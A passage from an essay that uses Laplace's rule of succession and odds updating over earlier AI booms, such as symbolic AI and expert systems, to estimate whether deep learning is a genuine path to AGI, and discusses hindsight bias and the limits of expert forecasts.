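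A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule gives the first boom an even chance of being genuine. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that the rule assumes no prior reason to favour one frequency over another. A forecaster who knew how rarely a new method solves a field's hardest problem might have given the first boom a chance of 1/10. After four failures, that forecaster would give the next boom a chance of 1/14. Someone who started with a 50% probability that no boom would ever open the way to AGI, and applied Laplace's rule to the other 50%, would now give the next boom a chance of 1/36.

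So the record justifies suspicion but doesn't give a precise probability. Even a rough one would have helped a forecaster in 1985, who could have counted symbolic AI and the perceptron as two failures and given expert systems a 1/4 chance of being a genuine new regime. Putting 1/4 of the weight on the 27% forecast and 3/4 on the 5.7% forecast gives 11%, which removes most of the error without requiring any knowledge of how expert systems worked.

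### Evidence that separates the present from the past

A forecaster should adjust the base rate for evidence that fits the present but not the past. The adjustment is easier to calculate with odds. A 1/6 chance that the restart is genuine means odds of 1 to 5. If deep learning passes a test, the new odds are the old odds times the chance that a genuine new regime would pass it, divided by the chance that a false one would.

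With so few past cases, no single test can shift the odds very far. Suppose that none of the four earlier booms passed a test. Laplace's rule then gives a false boom a 1/6 chance of passing. Even if a genuine regime were certain to pass, the odds could rise only by a factor of six:

| Earlier booms that passed the test | Chance that a false boom passes | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the new restart is genuine |
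|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 1/6 | 6 | 55% |
| One of four | 1/3 | 3 | 38% |
| Two of four | 1/2 | 2 | 29% |

If every boom, genuine or not, is sure to pass a test, then passing it multiplies the odds by one and the chance stays at 1/6. Sevilla and Erdil apply the same principle to earthquakes. A record that starts at the first known earthquake is bound to have one at the beginning, so they leave that earthquake out of the count.

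People call a period a boom because its money and staff are growing rapidly, so finding that growth again gives a forecaster no new information. The forecaster can still learn something from whether those inputs are sufficient. Similarly, a period dated from a breakthrough will always begin with an exciting result, so the excitement in 2012 is not evidence by itself.

Expert forecasts are only slightly better. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If experts make much the same forecasts in false booms as in genuine ones, another such forecast should hardly change the odds that a boom is genuine.

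A forecaster also shouldn't multiply the results of all six tests together. If each one tripled the odds, they would go from 1:5 to 729:5, a chance of more than 99%, and four old booms can't support that much confidence. The tests also overlap, because a general method tends to produce results on many tasks, and those results attract customers. A forecaster should treat passes on those three tests as closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

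### Were the tests chosen to favour the present?

Someone who knows how the earlier booms ended can always find something those booms lacked. In 1985, a supporter of expert systems could have required a program to match specialists in a blind trial, do a real job in a factory every day, keep its reasoning engine separate from its knowledge, and attract competing government programmes. Expert systems met all four requirements and the symbolic programs of 1965 met almost none, so the list would have made a restart in 1980 look well founded.

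The danger increases with the number of features a person considers. Suppose each feature has an even chance of appearing in any boom, whether or not it has anything to do with AGI. A given feature of deep learning will then be missing from all four earlier booms with probability 1/16. Someone who checked a hundred features of deep learning would find about six that set it apart by luck alone, enough for a list of six tests.

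The best reply is that critics raised most of these questions before deep learning existed. Shannon compared the size of simulated networks with the brain in 1963, and Dreyfus asked in 1965 whether success on formal problems would carry over to others. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 Fortune article that warned of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that once a simple program works, a truly intelligent one will follow. According to the article, people who tried the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion. These critics were asking whether the inputs were sufficient, whether the methods were general and whether further work would keep producing gains. They had no reason to favour deep learning, since it did not yet exist.

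The six tests don't all favor the present. Symbolic AI passed the test on expert expectation and expert systems partly passed the one on revenue, so someone who wanted deep learning to look unique would have left out both tests. The tests on generality and inputs also follow from the argument for a restart. If earlier researchers failed because they lacked something necessary, a forecaster has to ask what it was and whether people now have enough of it. The 1985 list doesn't test for this, since a blind trial in one branch of medicine can't show that an obstacle to AGI has gone.

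The reply is weakest for the test of predictable returns. The general worry is old, but asking for a measured formula became natural only after researchers found scaling laws. If a forecaster thinks a false boom would pass this test a third of the time, instead of a sixth, a pass should at most triple the odds, which would leave the chance at 38% instead of 55%.

Hindsight can also affect how people score the old booms, even if the tests are fair. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the Dartmouth proposal, warns that people come to believe past events were inevitable and that everyone should have known. The advice in *AI prediction case study 2* avoids much of this problem because computer scientists in 1965 could have followed it without knowing anything about later technology. The paper says they should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be partly right, and then watched whether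 their field kept repeating the same cycle of success, excitement, difficulties and stalling. Forecasters today can do the same by writing down, before the results are in, what kind of stall would make them move the start date back.
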